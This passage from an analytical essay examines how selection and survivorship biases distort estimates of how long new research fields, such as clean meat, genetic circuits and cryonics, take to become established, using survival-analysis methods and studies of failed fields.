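|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 established | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 9 | 2 established | 7/9 | 0.7 |
| 17 | 7 | 1 established | 6/7 | 0.6 |
| 19 | 6 | 1 established | 5/6 | 0.5 |
| 26 | 5 | 2 established | 3/5 | 0.3 |
| 31 | 3 | record of 1 ends | – | 0.3 |
| 40 | 2 | record of 1 ends | – | 0.3 |
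| 63 | 1 | 1 established | 0 | 0 |

The median is the age at which the share first reaches 0.5, which is 19 years, only one year more than the median of the successes. The share stays at exactly 0.5 until year 26, so a later age would also be defensible, but the usual practice is to take the first. This median is fairly secure because five of the ten fields were established by year 19, regardless of what happens later to the two unfinished fields.

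The mean changes more. It equals the area under the curve of shares: 5 years at 1, 11 years at 0.9, 1 year at 0.7, 2 years at 0.6, 7 years at 0.5 and 37 years at 0.3. The products add up to 31.4 years, compared with 23.5 for the successes alone. Snodin did the same calculation and reports 31.

The final stretch, from year 26 to year 63, contributes 11.1 of the 31.4 years, and its length depends on a single field, clean meat. After year 40, clean meat is the only field still under observation, so the estimate in effect assigns its finishing time to the two unfinished fields. An ordinary average of all ten fields, with 63 years entered for both unfinished ones, also gives 31.4.

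Clean meat's start date is disputed, and any mistake in it now counts three times in the mean. A reader suggested that Snodin and Kinniment had counted from when the idea was first suggested. Snodin replied that they had counted from the 1950s because they believed Willem van Eelen, an early champion of clean meat, had begun working on it then. Counting from 20 years later would lower the mean for all ten fields by 6 years, to 25.4.

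The mean of 31.4 years exists only because clean meat, the slowest of the ten fields, happened to succeed. If it had still been unestablished when the data ended, the curve would have stayed at 0.3, and according to *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting*, researchers can estimate a mean without extrapolating only if the curve reaches zero.

As a rule of thumb, *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* recommends ending the curve where fewer than five patients remain under observation. For the ten fields, that point comes at year 26, before the stretch that raises the mean. Even the earlier part of the curve is very uncertain. Seven of the ten fields were established by year 26. If the ten had been a random sample of all fields, which they were not, a standard 95% interval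 for the true share would run from about 35% to 93%.

### Whether the unfinished fields will succeed

The Kaplan-Meier calculation also assumes that cases whose records end are as likely to have the event later as cases of the same age that remain under observation, and Clark and colleagues explain that the method is valid only if this is true. Here, this means assuming that the two unfinished fields' prospects at ages 31 and 40 were as good as clean meat's at those ages. Because clean meat succeeded, the curve reaches zero, and the calculation treats eventual success as certain for both unfinished fields.

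Snodin gives reasons to doubt that. He and Kinniment judged that both fields faced resistance from mainstream scientists and had no early prototypes, while all eight successful fields had prototypes and faced no such resistance when they became established. Because of how the two fields were chosen, this contrast is only weak evidence about what fields need, but it is a reason to treat the two fields differently from clean meat.

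Cancer researchers have a similar difficulty with patients who never relapse. *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* explains that while patients remain under observation, nobody can separate those who are cured from those who will relapse later. A survival curve that levels off suggests that some are cured, but its level is a fair estimate of their share only if researchers have watched for long enough. Research fields can also need long observation. Clean meat, for example, was still unestablished at about 60 years old and succeeded three years later.

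The plausible range is therefore wide. If both unfinished fields had become established on the day the data ended, the mean for the ten would be 25.9 years. If neither ever does, at most 80% of the fields succeed and there is no mean time for all ten. Snodin acknowledges with the words "if ever" that these two may never become established. He also notes that the curve, taken literally, leaves no chance of a field taking more than 65 years, which cannot be right.

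### Failures that nobody recorded

The correction for unfinished fields works only because the two researchers found some. They found no abandoned fields, so any correction for those has to start from a guess. Suppose they missed ten, or forty. These numbers are meant only to show how sensitive the results are, not to estimate real failure rates.

| Dead fields added | Established by year 10 | Established by year 19 | Established by year 26 | Median time of the successes |
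|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 70% | 18 years |
| 10 | 5% | 25% | 35% | 18 years |
| 40 | 2% | 10% | 14% | 18 years |

The last column cannot change, because dead fields have no time to establishment. Checking the dates of the eight successful fields would therefore not reveal that the chance of success was 14% rather than 70%. The 19-year median for all fields also disappears when ten dead fields are added, because at most half of the twenty fields would ever be established, and only if both unfinished fields succeeded.

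When the imagined fields died doesn't affect these cumulative incidences, but it greatly affects a Kaplan-Meier calculation that treats those fields as censored cases. If ten fields died in year 3, for example, they would leave the count before the first success in year 5. The calculation would then produce the same table of shares as before, giving 70% by year 26 when the correct figure is 35%.

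Medical researchers have made this mistake when analyzing patient data. Alligon and colleagues cite data on people who received transplants of blood-forming stem cells, some of whom died before they could relapse. Treating these deaths as censored gives a 51.5% chance of relapse within five years, while counting death as a competing risk gives 31.6%. The first figure is higher because censoring treats patients who died as if they could still relapse.

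*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that some researchers interpret figures like the higher one as the chance of the event in "an ideal world" without the other events. For research fields, that would be a world in which no field dies. In the model with a = 0.02 and d = 0.08, the ideal-world figure is 45% by year 30, while 19% of fields actually get there. The ideal-world figure depends on the untestable assumption that the dead fields would have done as well as the others if they had survived.

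### What follows for the argument from past fields

The sample contains only famous fields that survived, but this is not a reason to expect a new field to be built faster. Adding slow fields back to the ten-field study lengthens the estimated times, by one year for the median and about eight for the mean. Adding dead fields back lowers the chance that a new field is established by any given age. In the constant-rate model, including dead fields also implies that a field protected from death would take longer than the successful fields did. That last result could fail if dying fields were mostly close to success, but anyone using this to argue for faster times would have to show that they were.

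The objection does count against pessimists who quote the 18-year median as the time a new field needs, since a new field may never be established. To argue that AI safety could mature sooner than the histories suggest, an optimist needs evidence of a different selection bias in the lists, toward unusually slow fields.

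## Selection that makes past fields look slow

Past fields can look slower than they were if researchers start counting too early, stop too late, or compile lists that favour slow fields. The evidence is strongest for start dates. Clean meat, the slowest field in Snodin and Kinniment's study, took 63 years by their count but only 14 if the count starts where a published history of the field begins.

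### Backdated origins

Once a field succeeds, people look for its forerunners and can usually find one. Winston Churchill predicted in 1932 that people would one day grow parts of an animal for food instead of the whole animal. Snodin and Kinniment don't count an idea alone as the start of a field, so they dated cultured meat from Willem van Eelen's work in the 1950s.

The reader who disputed this start date also compared it with the one for genetic circuits, the fastest field. Genetic circuits seemed to be dated from a later stage than the first idea, and this difference might explain most of the gap between 63 years and 5. Snodin replied that he and Kinniment knew of nobody who worked on genetic circuits until much later.

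In *Clean Meat*, a set of rough working notes that she and Snodin made public, Kinniment presents Van Eelen's work as modest. As a medical student in Amsterdam, he saw a piece of muscle grow outside the body and wondered whether people could produce food that way. He then tinkered part-time for decades while practising as a doctor. By the 1990s he had raised about $750,000, but Kinniment is not sure that he advanced the technology much. She thinks his biggest contribution was getting Dutch scientists interested in the idea.

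The figure of 63 years is fair under the study's rule, but for much of that time the field was little more than one part-time enthusiast, van Eelen. He was also waiting for medical researchers to learn to grow tissue, which took them the second half of the twentieth century. By 2004 they knew enough to make a plan for growing meat relatively easy, so someone who started then would have skipped most of his wait.

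Several later starts are plausible. NASA began funding research on cultured meat in about 1995 because it wanted food for long space flights, and in 1999 it gave Touro College a contract to grow fish fillets. Stephens, Sexton and Driessen (2019), in *Making Sense of Making Meat*, date the field's laboratory research from the early work at Touro, nearly 20 years before they wrote. In 2004 Jason Matheny founded New Harvest, a non-profit that supports public research on cultured meat, and a year later he and several tissue engineers published the first peer-reviewed paper on the subject.

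| Clean meat counted from | Years to 2013 | Median of the eight established fields | Mean of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Eelen's first work, about 1950 | 63 | 18 | 23.5 |
| NASA funding, about 1995 | 18 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| The Touro contract, 1999 | 14 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| New Harvest, 2004 | 9 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| First peer-reviewed paper, 2005 | 8 | 16.5 | 16.6 |

The new dates hardly change the median, but they lower the mean by about six years. They also invalidate the 31.4-year mean for all ten fields, which depended on clean meat taking longer than the two unfinished fields have so far.

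Genetic circuits could just as easily look slow with an earlier starting point. Kinniment's *Genetic Circuits* lists a forerunner from 1949, when Max Delbrück described how a biochemical system could have two stable states. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod proposed that cells respond to their surroundings through regulatory circuits, and biologists soon imagined building new ones. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced relevant funding in 1997, and two teams published the first working circuits in January 2000. Counting to those papers, the field took 39 years from Jacob and Monod's theory, or 3 years from the DARPA funding.

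The choice of start date matters more for the median of all ten fields, which is 19 years with the published dates. Counting clean meat from 1999 lowers the median to 17 years. Keeping the published date for clean meat but counting genetic circuits from 1961 raises it to 26.

Hindsight probably gives successful fields earlier start dates than failed ones. Kinniment's two sources for van Eelen's early experiments, a 2017 news article and a popular book that discusses surveys from 2016, both appeared after the televised burger tasting of 2013. If clean meat had faded in 2010, as she and Snodin think it could have, his patents would still exist, but probably nobody would have written about his student days.

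Existing records can correct much of this bias. Researchers could date the start of every field from an event with a dated record, such as the first grant for the field's stated goal, and apply the same rule to a new field like AI safety. Kinniment tried something similar with paper counts, looking for the first year in which a field either published 20 papers or began four years of rapid growth. For clean meat this was 2006, only seven years before the burger. But starting this late leaves out every field that died before it won a grant or began to grow.

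### Large and ambitious fields

The ten fields give only mixed support to Snodin's worry that "big" fields take especially long. He names AI, fusion power and quantum computing as the fields with the grandest or most distant goals. All three became established, and since genetic circuits took 5 years and clean meat took 63, these three must have taken between 16 and 26 years. Clean meat, the slowest, is one of the fields he calls comparatively small and unambitious. The two unfinished fields support his worry more, since both are very ambitious.

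A grand goal can bring in money early. Military or other strategic interests seem to have prompted the first work in AI, fusion and quantum computing. In fusion, a false report of success in 1951 convinced several governments that a race had begun, and they rapidly expanded their research. Once they saw that fusion was very hard and no longer militarily important, they declassified the work, and an open field formed at once. A modest project such as clean meat had no such race to help it.

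A field with a large goal is also different from a field with a large community. Fields that have many researchers today may be the ones that grew quickly. If so, Snodin and Kinniment's preference for large fields would bias their sample toward fast-growing fields.

Ten fields are too few to separate these effects. A better sample would consist of fields chosen by the goals researchers stated at the outset, regardless of the fields' present size. Early papers and grant proposals would make that possible for some fields, but someone would have to collect them.

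### Fields that stay visible for longer

Someone visiting a hospital on an ordinary day meets mostly long-stay patients, even if most people admitted that month went home within two days. This is length-biased sampling, in which long-lasting cases are more likely to be picked because they are visible for longer.

Suppose that every year people start one quick field, which takes 10 years to form, and one slow field, which takes 40. The true average is 25 years. At any given time, 10 quick fields and 40 slow ones are forming, so 80% of the fields in progress are slow. If a researcher picks some of these at random and follows them until they have formed, their formation times will be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 40 = 34 years on average.

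If fields start at a steady rate and their true times have mean μ and variance σ², the average time in such a sample is μ + σ²/μ. In the example this is 25 + 225/25 = 34, as before. The bias, σ²/μ, is zero if all fields take equally long and grows as their times spread out.

The times in the ten-field study vary widely. Clean meat was an emerging field for 63 years and genetic circuits for only 5, so a list of emerging fields made in a randomly chosen year would be more than 12 times as likely to include clean meat as genetic circuits.

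A list of successes does not necessarily have this bias. If researchers listed every field that became established between 1950 and 2020, each field would appear once, however long it took. The bias arises when people add fields they remember hearing about while those fields were still struggling. In the ten-field study, the most likely examples are the two unfinished fields, which had been around for decades. A proposal whose supporters gave up after five years would have been much harder to find.

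If a field's chance of selection is proportional to its duration, weighting each field by one divided by its duration cancels the extra visibility of longer-running fields. For the eight established fields, this lowers the mean from 23.5 years to 15.1 and the median from 18 to 16. The effect would be this large if selection had worked this way for all eight, which is unlikely. A proper correction would need a record of when and how each field came to the researchers' attention, and memories of this are probably too vague to use.

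### Quick successes that never became fields

Some efforts may succeed so quickly that a separate field never forms. An existing discipline adopts the methods, the researchers stay in their old departments, and nobody later thinks of the work as a new field. If this happens more often to quick successes than to slow ones, estimates based on lists of past fields will overstate how long it takes to build one.

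This is plausible, but good examples are hard to find. PCR, a technique from the 1980s for making many copies of a piece of DNA, comes close. Snodin thinks it probably helped start research on RNA medicines in the early 1990s. But PCR was a tool with no research goal of its own, so it doesn't show that a quick field disappeared. Cognitive ethology is a better example of absorption, because its approach to animal minds spread into the cognitive sciences, but that took decades, so it isn't evidence about quick successes.

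Tissue engineering suggests a related problem. Kinniment describes a meeting in the mid-1980s, possibly the field's key moment, at which Joseph Vacanti of the Children's Hospital approached Robert Langer of MIT about designing scaffolds for growing cells. They first published on the idea in 1988. During the 1990s researchers set up programmes in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan and China, and private companies had joined them by the end of the decade. If the field was self-sustaining by then, it took little more than ten years to build.

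Tissue engineering kept its own name and was not absorbed by another discipline, but the ten-field study includes it only as background to clean meat, which depended on it. Lists of fields could easily omit other quick fields that supply tools for slower ones, because they are treated as background. Whether tissue engineering was itself quick depends on the start date, since W. T. Green was already seeding cells onto scaffolds in the early 1970s.

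Historians cannot correct for absorption using existing lists of fields. An absorbed success and a failure can look the same decades later, because neither has a department, journal or society. To tell them apart, a historian would have to start from early grants or conference programmes and trace the people and their methods. Mistaking absorbed successes for failures would also make the chance of success look too low.

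### Late finishing lines

The 45-year median for social-change campaigns has a late endpoint, because it runs until large numbers of people benefit. For any single effort, a later endpoint can only lengthen the measured time.

Clean meat first went on sale in 2020, according to a newspaper report that Kinniment took at face value. Using that sale as the endpoint adds seven years to both versions of the field's history. The 63 years become 70, a small change, but the 14 years counted from the Touro contract become 21, an increase of 50%. If the endpoint were worldwide adoption, the field would still be unfinished.

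Using a late endpoint, such as wide use of a technology, also changes which fields are in the sample. It would exclude fusion power, for example, which has been an established field for decades. If the excluded fields are unusually slow, the remaining ones will make fields look quicker to build than they are, which partly offsets the longer time measured for each field.

This is the easiest bias to correct when the dates of a field's milestones are known. Researchers can record the year the field became self-sustaining and the year its product reached the public, and compare only durations that end at the same event. To correct the 45-year median, they would first need start and end dates for the 15 campaigns.

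### How the biases combine

| Selection effect | Effect on the estimate | Evidence of its size | Correction from existing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out dead fields | Chance of success too high; time shorter than if fields could not die, provided the risks are independent | 10 years instead of 50 in the constant-rate model | Not possible until someone finds the dead fields |
| Counting only fields established by today | Too short | 13.5 years instead of 50 in the model without deaths | Partial, if the list also includes unfinished fields |
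| Dropping known unfinished fields | Too short | Ten-field study: median 18 instead of 19, mean 23.5 instead of 31.4 | Possible |
| Preferring well-documented fields | Chance of success too high; effect on time unclear | Unknown | Difficult |
| Backdating origins | Too long | Clean meat: 63 years or 14 | Mostly possible |
| Preferring large, ambitious fields | Unclear, perhaps too long | The three grandest successes took 16 to 26 years | Not possible with ten fields |
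| Length-biased sampling | Too long | 34 years instead of 25 in the example | Possible only if the selection process is known |
| Missing quick successes that other disciplines absorbed | Too long; chance of success too low | No clear example | Very difficult |
| Using a late finishing line | Too long for each field | Clean meat: 7 more years to first sale | Possible where milestones have dates |

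Counting the rows on each side would not settle whether past fields were faster or slower than they look, because one large bias can outweigh several small ones. The largest effects may also come from fields that nobody has listed. If the ten-field study left out three quick successes that took 5 years each, adding them would lower its median from 19 years to 17. If it left out three fields that are still not established after 40 years, adding them would raise the median to 26. Both omissions are plausible, and we cannot tell by reasoning alone how many fields of each kind are missing.

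The net bias may also depend on what is being estimated. A list that omits many fields that died could greatly overstate a new field's chance of being established by year 20, even if it also overstated how long fields take to become established. To find the net effect, researchers would need a list of the fields people were trying to build in some past year, made before anyone knew which would succeed, and a record of what happened to each one.

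## What is known about fields that failed

Nobody has a list of the fields that people were trying to build in, say, 1970, so most evidence about failure comes from a few histories and from studies of smaller units such as grants and topics. Failures matter for advice on how to build a field as well as for estimates of how long it takes. Suppose someone who hopes to found a science of wild-animal welfare interviews the founders of eight established fields, and all eight held a conference and started a journal early on. The founders of failed fields may have done the same, in which case the interviews could not show that either step helps.

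### Why failures are hard to find

Finding failed research takes a lot of work even when a funder has listed every project from the start. For *The Challenges of Identifying Significant Epistemic Failure in Science*, Lehmann, Borggräfe and Gläser (2022) looked for failed projects whose scientists they could interview. They reasoned that some "high-risk, high-reward" grants must have failed, and started with 3,689 from the European Research Council and 678 from the US National Institutes of Health, all due to end by 2019. They kept the projects with no more than three publications, then searched for publications that the databases had missed. Finally, they read the funding notes in every article that the remaining grant-holders had published since their projects began. This left 30 candidates, 13 European and 17 American.

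That is 0.7% of the grants, but it isn't a failure rate. The three researchers wanted to be fairly sure that the projects they found had failed, and they accepted that they would miss others, because a failed project can easily produce four papers.

Scientists whose projects fail often don't know what to publish. Authors, editors and reviewers tend to prefer positive results, and negative ones take longer to appear and attract fewer citations, especially in biology and medicine. An idea that never becomes a workable research question leaves even less of a record, because nobody applies for a grant to study it.

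A dead field also has no later members to write its history. The failures that do get recorded are often those within a movement that later succeeded. Muehlhauser describes the first conservative public-interest law firms in the United States. Their founders organised them by region, which tied them to local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever government action suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz set out these mistakes in a report for the Scaife Foundation, and conservative funders changed their strategy. The first attempt is probably well documented because the movement succeeded on its second.

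Failure is also partly a judgement, and the people involved may disagree about it. Lehmann and colleagues define it as not achieving the goals of a research project or programme, but they point out that researchers often change their goals when they expect problems. In the 1960s and 1970s the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves, and he was convinced that he had succeeded. His colleagues thought his apparatus was not sensitive enough and his signals were far too strong to fit the theory, and they soon stopped taking his work seriously. Other physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 with a different kind of instrument. A historian could therefore list Weber's work as a failed programme or as the beginning of a field that took half a century to succeed.

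Whether a field counts as failed can also depend on when it is judged. According to Snodin, when research on RNA medicines stalled in the mid-1990s, people came to see it as a dead end that was not worth funding, particularly as other gene therapies looked more promising. A list of failed fields drawn up in 2000 could reasonably have included RNA medicines. By contrast, cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen at around room temperature, went on attracting researchers and sponsors long after scientists in general had dismissed it.

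### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

The fullest histories of disappointing fields are about two non-starters, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics began in the 1960s, and by the mid-2010s companies had frozen only about 250 people. Molecular nanotechnology, which a small group has promoted since the mid-1980s, is the proposal to build tiny machines, called assemblers, that would precisely bond atoms together one by one. When the US government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative in the early 2000s, officials largely excluded Eric Drexler, the field's founder, and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. That work makes up most of what people now call nanotechnology, so a search of titles for "nanotechnology" would wrongly count the original field as a success.

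Muehlhauser thinks the two fields may have made the same mistakes. Their advocates wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and got a lot of media attention. This annoyed scientists in the neighbouring fields, cryobiology and chemistry, who felt that an idea with no compelling evidence was getting more notice than their own research. Some also wrongly suspected that the attention had brought in large sums of money. The advocates made things worse by dismissing cryobiology and chemistry in print, although these fields were the obvious sources of recruits and funding.

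Scientists in neighbouring fields then worked to keep them out. Cryobiologists, for example, are said to have called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed the rules of their professional societies to block new members with ties to cryonics, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. Most of these details come from a cryonicist, who Muehlhauser notes may be biased.

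He is very uncertain whether any of this slowed the two fields. Nobody has revived a frozen person or built an assembler, so the fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims are doubtful. If so, the hostility resulted from the weak evidence and would have mattered little by itself.

His successful cases also give reasons for doubt. Scholars in law and economics, which uses economic theory to analyse legal rules, were also rude to people in neighbouring fields. A former dean of the University of Chicago Law School recalled that people like Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then publish articles explaining that the specialists were completely wrong. The field was still entering the academic mainstream by the 1980s. Bioethicists annoyed many doctors, who felt that medical ethics needed medical expertise, but bioethics became established.

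It is also unclear whether early publicity causes fields to fail. Clean meat received a great deal of publicity, and the televised burger tasting of 2013 seems to have helped the field. The outcome may depend on whether a field has something to show when its critics respond, or on whether neighbouring fields want to take over its subject. American doctors had largely neglected medical ethics, which left room for others to take it up. But these are guesses that fit four or five cases, and a different set of cases would probably suggest different ones.

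### The two unestablished fields in the ten-field study

Atomically precise manufacturing and the anti-ageing programme SENS lacked prototypes and met resistance from mainstream scientists, unlike all eight of Snodin and Kinniment's successes. The two groups looked fairly similar on most of the other 29 conditions, none of which held for all eight successes and for neither of these two. Snodin and Kinniment assessed each success as of the year it was established and the other two as of 2020.

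This could be a coincidence. There are 45 ways to pick two fields out of ten, so a condition that is missing from exactly two fields and is unrelated to success has a 1 in 45 chance of being missing from the two unestablished ones. If each of the 29 conditions were missing from exactly two fields, and all were unrelated to one another, two or more would be missing from the unestablished pair by luck about 14% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because those assumptions make a chance match more likely. However, the two conditions may not be separate pieces of evidence. Snodin suggests that a lack of prototypes could simply mean that a goal is very ambitious and still far off, and mainstream scientists are likely to object to such goals.

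How the two fields were selected is a bigger problem than luck. Almost any unestablished field that the researchers heard of through futurists and similar circles would have faced scientific pushback, whether or not pushback does harm. Fields that faded because nobody cared enough to object would not have reached the sample. Muehlhauser's evidence on hostility from neighbouring fields is not an independent check, because the molecular nanotechnology he discusses is one of these two fields under another name.

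Scientific opposition doesn't always win. Coccia (2019), in *How do scientific disciplines evolve in applied sciences?*, recalls the 1982 discovery of quasicrystals, solids whose atoms are well ordered but never form a repeating pattern. The discovery contradicted the textbooks. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, spent much of the last decade of his life trying to prove that quasicrystals were really ordinary crystals. All his models were wrong, and by 1992 crystallographers had changed the official definition of a crystal. Unlike advocates of cryonics or assemblers, the discoverers had measurements that others could check.

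### Following every new topic

A better design is to list every candidate at the start and see what becomes of each. *Topics Emerged in the Biomedical Field and Their Characteristics* (Lu, Yang and Wang, 2021) did this for topics in medical research. Trained indexers label the articles in PubMed, a biomedical database, with subject terms from a controlled list called MeSH. The researchers took the terms added to MeSH between 2001 and 2010, removed those that appeared only to rename or regroup older concepts, and counted the articles on each of the remaining 1,279 up to the end of 2019.

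The study classed a topic as emerged if at least 25 articles were indexed under it in any one year. A topic that later fell below 25 for two years running was classed as not sustained, or as fluctuating if it then recovered.

| Outcome by the end of 2019 | Topics | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet emerged | 795 | 62.2% |
| Emerged and sustained | 315 | 24.6% |
| Emerged, not sustained | 101 | 7.9% |
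| Emerged and fluctuated | 68 | 5.3% |

Most new topics stayed small, and 26 had no articles at all. But the 62% partly reflects the threshold, which Lu and colleagues set just above the 75th percentile of average yearly counts, so a majority was always likely to fall short. Topics also had unequal time to catch on, from about 18 years for a term added in 2001 to only nine for one added in 2010, so many of those that fell short are better described as not having caught on yet.

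The researchers also excluded any term that had since been deleted from MeSH, which removed some failures before the count began. If MeSH's managers tend to delete terms that nobody uses, the true share of topics that never caught on is higher than 62%, but it is impossible to say how much higher without knowing how many terms were excluded.

Success rates differed greatly by type of topic. Of the 13 topics in technology, industry and agriculture, 11 emerged and sustained their popularity, compared with only 20 of the 299 organisms. Topics with at least one clinical trial among their articles had a median of 272 articles, against 45 for the rest, and in a statistical model their odds of becoming popular were about nine times higher. Lu and colleagues read this as a sign that medical relevance attracts attention. That is plausible, but a topic with thousands of articles also has far more chances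 to include a trial, so popularity probably explains some of the association.

They then tried to predict which topics would end up in the most popular quarter of those added in the same year, using only information available after one year. The model's predictions were correct about 74% of the time, compared with about 75% for predicting that no topic would reach the top quarter. The model was still of some use, because about half of the topics it picked did reach the top quarter, twice the rate for topics in general. It missed 62% of the topics that reached the top quarter.

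Most indexed topics do not closely resemble research fields. More than half of the terms are chemicals or drugs, and nearly a quarter are organisms. Malate dehydrogenase (NADP+), for example, is one of the enzymes with no articles, but nobody was trying to build a field around it, so its obscurity is not evidence of a failed attempt. A few terms, such as RNA interference and quantum dots, are closer to fields. The dates also follow the indexers' timetable more than the pace of science. The sample has 20 terms from 2001 and 478 from 2006.

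A concept also appears in articles before it gets a term, so a topic has already passed one selection when measurement begins. A proposed field with a dozen supporters and three papers may never get a term. These results support the claim that most new scientific topics stay small, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate for fields.

### Following subjects on a preprint server

In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021) collected 1.46 million articles posted up to 2018 on arXiv, an open repository of scientific papers. Authors label their arXiv articles with subjects from a fixed list, and the researchers treated each of 175 subjects as a field. They calculated each field's share of all articles on the site for every year.

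Most fields seemed to rise and then fall, so the researchers fitted each one with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided hump that climbs quickly and declines slowly:

G(t) = (1/β) · e^(−(t − α)/β) · e^(−e^(−(t − α)/β))

Here t is the number of years since the field's first article, α is the time of the peak and β sets the width of the hump. If we measure each field's time as (t − α)/β, all the humps should fall on the same curve, whether a field took five or twenty years to peak.

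The curve fitted 66 of the 72 fields the researchers analysed. They excluded the other 103 of the 175 by requiring at least ten years of activity, a single peak, and a peak at least three years from either end of the data. The last rule excludes fields whose share was still growing in 2018, and the single-peak rule excludes fields that revived after a quiet period if the revival produced a second peak. The researchers had good technical reasons for these rules, since a curve that rises and falls can't be fitted reliably to a field that has only risen. But after removing every field that had not yet started to decline, they could hardly have found that fields keep growing. Right truncation probably also makes the remaining fields' average time to peak too short as an estimate for fields in general.

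A field can also lose share without shrinking, because the number of articles on arXiv doubles about every six years. A field whose share halves in that time is still publishing about as many papers as before.

A subject label is much closer to a research field than an index term is. The largest fields in the analysis include combinatorics, materials science and computational complexity, all of which have their own specialists. The study's main limitation as evidence about failure is that a subject presumably gets onto the list only after a fair number of people work on it. The study therefore describes how 175 fields aged after they had already gained a foothold.

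The same problem affects what the researchers learned about young fields, because all 72 fields they studied took off. Articles from the earliest stage had about two authors on average, compared with 4.5 in the last stage, and they mixed more subjects, often ones that rarely appear together. Teams in fields that fizzled out may have looked just the same, so these findings don't show that small, mixed teams help a field take off.

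Co-author networks might eventually give a more useful measure. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) uses tools from statistical physics to detect when a field's collaboration network changes its overall structure as the field forms. A measure like this could at least check the years of establishment that Snodin and Kinniment had to judge themselves. It could also show whether the researchers behind proposals that never became fields ever formed a connected community, though someone would first have to find those proposals.

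Other publication counts include only successful fields. Coccia reports that the upswing in publications lasts about 80 years on average in the research fields that support experimental physics. Physicists still use these fields, so the average is drawn from survivors. It may also overstate how long a field takes to build, because a field can support itself for most of an upswing.

### One subject in several countries

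Another way to include failures in a sample is to follow one field across countries. Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, asked why psychology took hold first in Germany and not in France, Britain or the United States. Because the subject is the same everywhere, its difficulty or appeal cannot explain the difference, whereas it could explain a difference between cryonics and quantum computing. The remaining explanations are features of the countries, such as their universities and the careers open to scholars.

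The design has weaknesses. It covers only four countries, which differed in many ways at once. Psychology eventually became established in all of them, so the design compares early starts with late ones and provides little evidence about fields that died everywhere. Ben-David and Collins also give a crucial role to Wilhelm Wundt, and historians have questioned parts of their account. Still, a late start in one country is a useful kind of failure for studying speed, because it left records and has a date.

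### What histories of successes can still teach

Management researchers have argued about the same problem for longer, because business books are mostly about successful firms. The standard warning is Denrell's 2003 paper *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*. Denrell argues that survivorship bias can make risky practices in particular look better than they are.

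Suppose 100 proposed research fields each launch a big public campaign before they have results, and 100 others work quietly. Of the fields that campaign, 20 grow to 500 researchers each and 80 die. The quiet fields all survive with 100 researchers each. The average is 100 researchers per field under either approach. But someone who looks only at surviving fields will see that those that campaigned are five times as large, and may advise every new field to campaign, even though four out of five that do so will die.

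More data about failures would not remove every difficulty. In a 2004 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Denrell says that people describe the same behaviour differently once they know the outcome, calling a risky decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't. Histories of fields can have the same fault. Snodin credits DNA nanotechnology to "a dogged champion" who worked on it for 20 years. Advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology have been at least as persistent, but people don't cite their persistence to explain how those fields turned out. Denrell also concedes that even with a complete sample, luck and the number of variables would make the causes of success hard to identify.

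*Stop Worrying About Survivorship Bias With This One Weird Trick*, an article on Commoncog, a website that teaches business through case histories, argues that readers should take from a history only that something can happen, not a general lesson. A claim that weak can be supported without studying failures. The article draws on the psychologist Rand Spiro, who studied how doctors handle diseases that look different in every patient. He found that experts rely less on general rules than on fragments of earlier cases, which they combine to make sense of a new one.

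The reply is right that a single case can show that something is possible. But a field-builder usually wants to know what to do, and "this can happen" is true of nearly every strategy that has worked once. Collections of cases can mislead as well. A doctor who had read only about patients who recovered would be badly prepared to treat the others. Commoncog cites the habits of Warren Buffett, Charlie Munger and other famous investors as proof that good readers of history can ignore survivorship bias, but many investors who lost their money may have read just as much business history.

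Some conclusions from successes are nevertheless quite safe. Genetic circuits became established in 5 years by Snodin and Kinniment's dates, so a technology field can be built that fast, however many failures remain undiscovered. Most of the eight established fields had no prestigious advocate and faced no international competition when they became established, so a new field can do without either, though both might still help. The two unestablished fields had risk-tolerant funding for a decade or more, so such funding is not enough by itself.

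Histories can also show how one step led to another. In RNA medicine, a known safety problem stopped the work, two people solved it after about a decade, and the field recovered. This is decent evidence about what held the field back, because the steps are dated and the scientists explained the obstacle at the time. But we can't use it to estimate how often such persistence succeeds without knowing how many scientists spent ten years on a problem and never solved it.

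Conditions that every success shares are harder to interpret. Some are almost part of the definition of an established field. For example, a field could hardly support itself without researchers who know one another, so it is unsurprising that established fields have them. Prototypes are more interesting, since all eight successes had one. If prototypes had no connection with success, the chance that all eight would have one is 1 in 256 if half of all proposed fields built one, but 66% if 95% did. In the second case, the pattern would be almost no evidence that prototypes matter. Interpreting it therefore requires knowing how many failed fields had prototypes, and the only evidence so far comes from two fields that are still active.

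## Choosing the comparison fields

Even a complete list of past fields, including the failures, would not settle which ones to compare a new field with. Suppose 60% of life-science fields on the list became established within 20 years, but only 20% of fields with very distant goals did. A new life-science field with a very distant goal belongs to both groups, so its founders could quote either figure.

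### One case and many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In a hypothetical example from *The Logic of Chance*, by the Victorian logician John Venn, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, so whether moving there looks wise depends on which group he is compared with.

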